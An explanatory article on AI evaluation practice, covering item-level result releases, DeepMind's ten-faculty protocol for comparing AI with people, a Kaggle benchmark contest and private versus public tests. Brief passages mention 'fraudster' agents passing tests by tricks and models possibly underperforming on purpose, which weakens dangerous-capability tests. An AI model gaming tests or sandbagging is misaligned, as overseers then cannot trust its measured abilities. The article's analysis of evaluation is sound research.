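The article does not discuss a fourth problem, contamination, in which test items end up in a model's training data. In a summary he wrote that July, Burnell gave contamination as one reason benchmarks go out of date so quickly. Publishing full details of every test item could make them go out of date even sooner. It is also hard to reconcile with keeping tests private, which Burnell and other colleagues later favoured.

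*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere, replies that if developers know exactly which items are in a benchmark, they can filter them out of their training data, and outsiders can check whether they did. Where the risk is too great, evaluators can hold some items back, give access only to verified researchers or wait before publishing. Filtering depends on developers' goodwill, so the restrictions are probably better for the tests that matter most.

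### Reception and later practice

Much of the early coverage was about chatbots, although the article's most striking examples were image classifiers. OpenAI had recently announced that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks* (2023), Burnell objected that this score was not enough to judge whether a lawyer could rely on GPT-4, because OpenAI's report gave no details of the questions it had failed. Those questions might be the ones that come up most often in practice.

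Burnell was more sympathetic to companies' secrecy about how they build their models. He told VentureBeat that companies believe they need it to stay competitive, and "honestly, I don't think they are wrong about that". But he worried that the same secrecy would let them hide failures and pick out flattering results. He wanted independent groups to have access to the models and thought regulation would probably be necessary.

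Three years later, the researchers who work most closely with evaluation data still describe instance-level results as scarce. The Johns Hopkins position paper calls them "rarely shared", and *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) calls standardised example-level data "rare in current evaluation reporting". These are general judgements, not counts like Gundersen and Kjensmo's, so they don't show whether the 4% figure has risen or which developers release the most.

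Several benchmark projects publish such data. The *Science* article praised HELM for releasing results on every instance, and Burnell and other colleagues used HELM's public data for their factor analysis of language models. The position paper lists HELM, Chatbot Arena and the Open LLM Leaderboard as large repositories, and says that some of them release item-level details, though in inconsistent formats.

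Both 2026 teams have tried to fix the formats. The Johns Hopkins group and its partners built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. Batzner and colleagues, who cite the *Science* article, created a standard file format and a shared database that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Most of its entries are aggregate scores, which contributors took largely from published papers. Instance-level results go in a separate, optional file. Requiring that file would have excluded most of the existing evidence, but because it is optional, contributors can meet the new standard without publishing the instance-level results that Burnell and colleagues asked for.

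Releasing detailed results probably takes less work than it used to. An evaluation already produces a record for each instance, so researchers only have to keep, check and upload it. Batzner and colleagues provide software that converts the logs of three common testing tools, including Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed.

Researchers have already used the available data to find faults that an average score would not show. The OpenEval team examined about 1,000 simple deduction puzzles, in which a model is told, for instance, that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and has to say what Emily is afraid of. If the puzzles measured only deduction, the animal in the answer should not matter. But when the team grouped the puzzles by which models passed them, all the puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf"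 fell into another. Some models apparently did well partly because they favoured certain animals.

Batzner and colleagues checked HELM's results by rerunning three models on 14 of its benchmarks and comparing the scores with HELM's records instance by instance. On one reasoning test, the official records for the model Pythia contained empty answers, which had scored zero. The rerun produced answers, some of them right, so the official score partly reflected a fault in how the model had been run. On another test, the two runs had used different questions because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows.

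## Measuring AI against people on ten cognitive abilities

Detailed results can show where an AI system fails, but not whether people would have failed on the same questions. Burnell and colleagues proposed a way to make that comparison in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind released in March 2026. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that matches the range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, the paper's last author and a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the term in 2001, unaware that Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. People have since applied it to many different capable systems, which makes it hard to check claims about how close AGI is. To test such claims, researchers need a list of abilities and a procedure for measuring them.

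### The ten faculties

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and interpreting images, sounds and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions such as mouse movements |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Storing information and retrieving it later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
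| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back unhelpful responses, switching approach |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular domain |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social situations and responding appropriately |

The first eight faculties are building blocks. Problem solving and social cognition are composites because they use several building blocks at once. Someone calming an angry customer, for example, has to notice the anger, remember what went wrong and hold back a sharp reply.

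The list of ten faculties comes from research on people, whereas Burnell's 2023 factor analysis found three abilities in language models' scores. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

The taxonomy covers what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. For example, psychologists often divide human memory into short-term and long-term stores, but those are mechanisms of the brain, and an AI system may have nothing like them. Testers can still measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. They can therefore compare a person with a program that works in a completely different way, and developers don't have to adopt any particular design.

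The drawback of measuring only success is that a trick that works counts as an ability. The "fraudster" agents from the Animal-AI study, for example, would be credited with real object permanence. Burnell and colleagues rely on varied tasks to prevent this, since a trick that works on one kind of task will often fail on another.

Some of the abilities are hard to separate. Learning and memory are difficult to test independently, although a few failures clearly belong to one or the other. A system that never takes in a correction has a learning problem, while one that takes it in and later loses it has a memory problem. Text is also an awkward case because people read with their eyes or fingers, while language models receive text directly. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person reading it.

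### From test scores to a profile

The protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should target a specific ability, and the tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them. Ideally the test items stay private so that no system can have seen them in training. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.

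Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary education, roughly equivalent to a US high-school diploma. They set this minimum because many real-world tasks depend on knowledge and skills developed through education.

Finally, testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

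Suppose a system outperforms 90% of people on nine faculties but only 20% on metacognition. Its average is

(9 × 90 + 20) / 10 = 83

which is far above the human median of 50. Yet most people are better than this system at judging when they might be wrong, and a hospital deciding whether to let it work unsupervised would need to know that.

Burnell and colleagues would expect such a system to struggle in at least some real-world contexts, and one that beats the median on all ten faculties to do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want to examine it further, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

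Most people would also fail to beat the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would succeed (0.5¹⁰). People who do well on one ability tend to do well on others, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about 9% would succeed, assuming normally distributed scores.

Each faculty's percentile is also an aggregate score, so it has the drawbacks Burnell described in 2023. Memory, for example, includes knowledge of facts, recall of particular events and remembering to do something later. A language model that answers more law and medicine questions correctly than anyone in the sample might score well on memory overall even if it cannot retrieve what a user told it last week. The taxonomy lists these abilities separately, so testers could report a score for each.

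Percentiles can also exaggerate small gaps. If nearly everyone gets full marks on an easy test, a system that makes one mistake will rank near the bottom.

Burnell and colleagues want testers to report the uncertainty around every estimate. A task may have poor instructions or fail to isolate the faculty it is meant to measure. An AI system can also give very different answers when asked the same question twice. The human sample adds uncertainty too, especially at the extremes. In a sample of 100 people, the 99th percentile depends on one or two people.

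Google DeepMind has since built a test for inconsistent answers. Kelly (2026), who also co-wrote the framework, announced the benchmark of 544 prompts in November 2026 in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that it checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. The benchmark measures reliability and does not produce a cognitive profile.

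The profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* are hypothetical, and the paper contains no scores for real systems. Burnell and colleagues thought existing benchmarks were not good enough to produce such scores. Many benchmarks were public, so models might have trained on the answers, and some faculties had few tests.

### A contest to fill the gaps

When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, they also launched a contest to create more tests, hosted on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions. It had five tracks, one for each of the abilities where they thought tests were scarcest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall. Entrants had a month, until 16 April, and the results were due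 on 1 June.

Turn Bench won a prize in the executive functions track. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, its co-creator, zxsimon, describes two sets of simple games that force a player to change plans. In the farm games, the player spends each turn either gathering resources or building a farm that will produce them later, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake", then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

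The battle games resemble a simplified Pokémon in which the player must discover which creatures beat which. Some models struggled, but all five people who tried the games found them easy. That comparison suggests a weakness in those models, but it falls far short of the baseline in the protocol. With only five people, percentiles come in steps of 20, and if all five win easily, a slightly weak player and a very weak one would get the same percentile.

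zxsimon has doubts about the whole approach as well. One is whether language models have "cognitive abilities" at all, since their resemblance to people breaks down when researchers look inside them. A taxonomy of what systems accomplish can largely sidestep this objection. A more practical worry is whether success in a small game predicts success at real work. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking test scores to how people do in their jobs, while little such evidence exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues concede much of this point. They have theoretical reasons to think that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, but they acknowledge that researchers still need to demonstrate such links.

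nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece, reports that the results came out on 1 June and that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats an accusation from online commenters that another grand prize winner was low-quality, AI-generated work. The piece does not examine the entry, so it is weak evidence that the accusation is true.

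Kang and Aaron (2026), of Kaggle, said in *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, a talk given during the contest, that assessing innovation and creativity still required human experts and that getting those experts to agree took work. Even good judging would not establish that a benchmark measures the faculty it is named after. To find out, researchers would have to check whether its scores agree with other tests of the same faculty and predict how systems behave elsewhere.

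### One AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), published five months before the framework, also divides intelligence into ten abilities, but it adds the results together. It compares AI with a well-educated adult. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
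| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores are more than a year old, so they don't show how current systems perform, but they illustrate the method. GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total without gaining a point for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. A system with full marks on everything else would reach 90% even if it couldn't retain anything new. Any gap keeps the total below 100%, so someone who only wants to know whether a system is AGI can rely on it, but it could easily mislead someone who takes 90% to mean nearly AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues also publish the ten separate scores, which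 reduces this problem.

The two lists only partly overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics and speed their own categories, but not metacognition or attention. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it alongside each faculty.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their categories from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed mainly through a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory has much stronger support than any account of AI abilities. But abilities that vary separately among people may not do so among AI systems, so evidence from people can't show that these are the right categories for AI. The same doubt applies to the ten faculties in Burnell's framework.

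Burnell and colleagues cite *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, as an example of earlier work and object that such efforts miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The Burnell team's plan for sampling people is better than a general reference to a well-educated adult, but Hendrycks and colleagues had already scored real models.

### Should people be the yardstick?

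Two of Burnell's former collaborators, Hernández-Orallo and Cheke, have a more basic disagreement. In "The next Turing tests", a 2026 article in *Science*, they and five colleagues argue that researchers still think too much about whether AI resembles people. Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Few researchers now use it formally, but Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and their colleagues think its focus on human likeness still shapes discussion of AGI, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research centre.

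They propose three other standpoints. "Diversity" means judging whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, instead of ranking all systems by how close they are to human level. "Partnership" concerns whether working with AI empowers people or makes them dependent and less skilled. "Systemicity" concerns a system's effects on society, including on people who never use it.

Burnell and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism, perhaps because Hernández-Orallo and Cheke gave them feedback on the framework. They write that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for artificial systems, and that AI already has abilities people lack, such as generating images directly or perceiving with lidar, which measures distance with lasers. They call the taxonomy a starting point and expect later versions to include abilities that don't fit the current one.

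A profile also suits the diversity standpoint better than a single score. A company choosing software to read scans could look at perception and ignore social cognition. But it would still need to know how accurate the software must be for the job, and a percentile among ordinary adults doesn't show that. Software could read mammograms better than 95% of adults and still not be accurate enough, because hardly any adults are radiologists.

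The framework is much less useful for assessing partnership and systemicity. Comparison with human abilities is a reasonable way to measure AGI, as Burnell and colleagues define it, but a poor way to judge whether a system benefits people. For example, a student's essays might improve with an AI tutor that scores highly on all ten faculties, while the student's ability to write without it declines. Only a study that followed the student could detect this.

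### What a system tends to do

Burnell and colleagues state that a cognitive profile is not enough to judge whether a system is safe, because it describes what the system can do and not its propensities, or what it tends to do. They want separate tests of how willing a system is to take risks, how well its behaviour aligns with human values, how it usually solves problems and how it treats people, but they leave the design of those tests to other work.

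Kaggle runs poker games between language models, and Kang and Aaron report that xAI's Grok frequently bets everything it has. Some newer models do worse than their predecessors because they are more risk-averse. A low score could therefore reflect caution instead of a lack of skill, and a user who wanted an AI to manage money might prefer the cautious model.

A model's propensities can also distort measurements of its abilities. While testing Turn Bench, zxsimon wondered whether models were deliberately making poor moves, perhaps to please the user they were playing against. If a model can deliberately underperform, a low score on a test of a dangerous ability is weaker evidence that the model lacks that ability. Testers can vary the instructions and incentives to see whether the score changes, but they can't be sure that they have seen the model's best effort.

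Burnell and colleagues call it "absolutely critical" that, before deployment, a system is tried in the setting where people will use it, and they do not think cognitive tests can replace such trials. A self-driving car, for example, has to identify a hazard in time to brake, and a test of whether it can identify hazards at all would not measure whether it does so quickly enough. Cognitive tests can help explain failures found in these trials.

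They also recommend testing whole systems, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use. The tools can make a large difference to the results. Kang described a dispute over a benchmark that Kaggle had published with one AI company. A competitor reran it with a feature called compaction, which Kaggle had not enabled for any model, and got substantially better results for its own model. Both sets of results could be accurate, since they came from different systems.

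Testing a whole system, including its tools, makes its faculties harder to measure separately. If the system can look up historical dates online, a memory test measures how well it searches. Burnell and colleagues suggest deciding for each test which tools to allow, and giving people the same ones. This makes the comparison fairer, but if people can use a search engine, the test no longer measures their memory either.

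### Private tests and public results

The protocol and Burnell's 2023 guidelines both center on breaking results down by ability and designing tests around specific capabilities. But they are hard to reconcile on disclosure, because the guidelines call for releasing information about every test item and the protocol calls for keeping the items private.

The reasons for keeping the tests secret are stronger now than in 2023. A profile is meant to show how well a system handles problems it hasn't practised, so leaked answers would undermine it. A system allowed to search the internet might also find a published answer during the test.

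The protocol calls for private test items, but Kang and Aaron say Kaggle's contests are meant partly to produce open-source results, so that other people can learn from the entries and build on them. Any winning test with public items would need new, private ones to meet the protocol's standard.

Secrecy also makes some problems harder to find. The OpenEval team needed the deduction puzzles themselves to spot that some models favoured certain animals. If the test's designers had released only scores and labels such as "deduction, easy", nobody outside would have thought to look at the animals. The protocol's independent auditor could catch some faults of this kind, but a few auditors will have fewer ideas than a whole research community.

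Releasing different things at different times could reconcile the two positions, although this is an inference from the two papers and Burnell doesn't state it in either. Testers could immediately publish each system's score on every item, along with the item's features and the anonymous scores of the human sample. They would withhold the items' wording from the public but show the auditor everything. Once new items had replaced the old ones, testers could publish the old ones in full so that anyone could check the earlier results.

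Games like Turn Bench might make this easier. A designer could publish the rules and some practice games but keep secret which creatures beat which in the real test. A model could still train on the practice games, so testers would need to check that a higher score reflected better general planning, not just familiarity with the format.

Replacing items is expensive because people have to take the new ones as well. Testers could reduce the cost by keeping some private items in both versions and using them to put the old and new scores on a common scale. The approach also depends on trusting AI companies not to keep the questions, since testing a model that runs on a company's own servers usually requires sending it the questions. Google DeepMind would be in a particularly awkward position if it held the private tests for its own models and its competitors', so an outside body should probably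 hold them.
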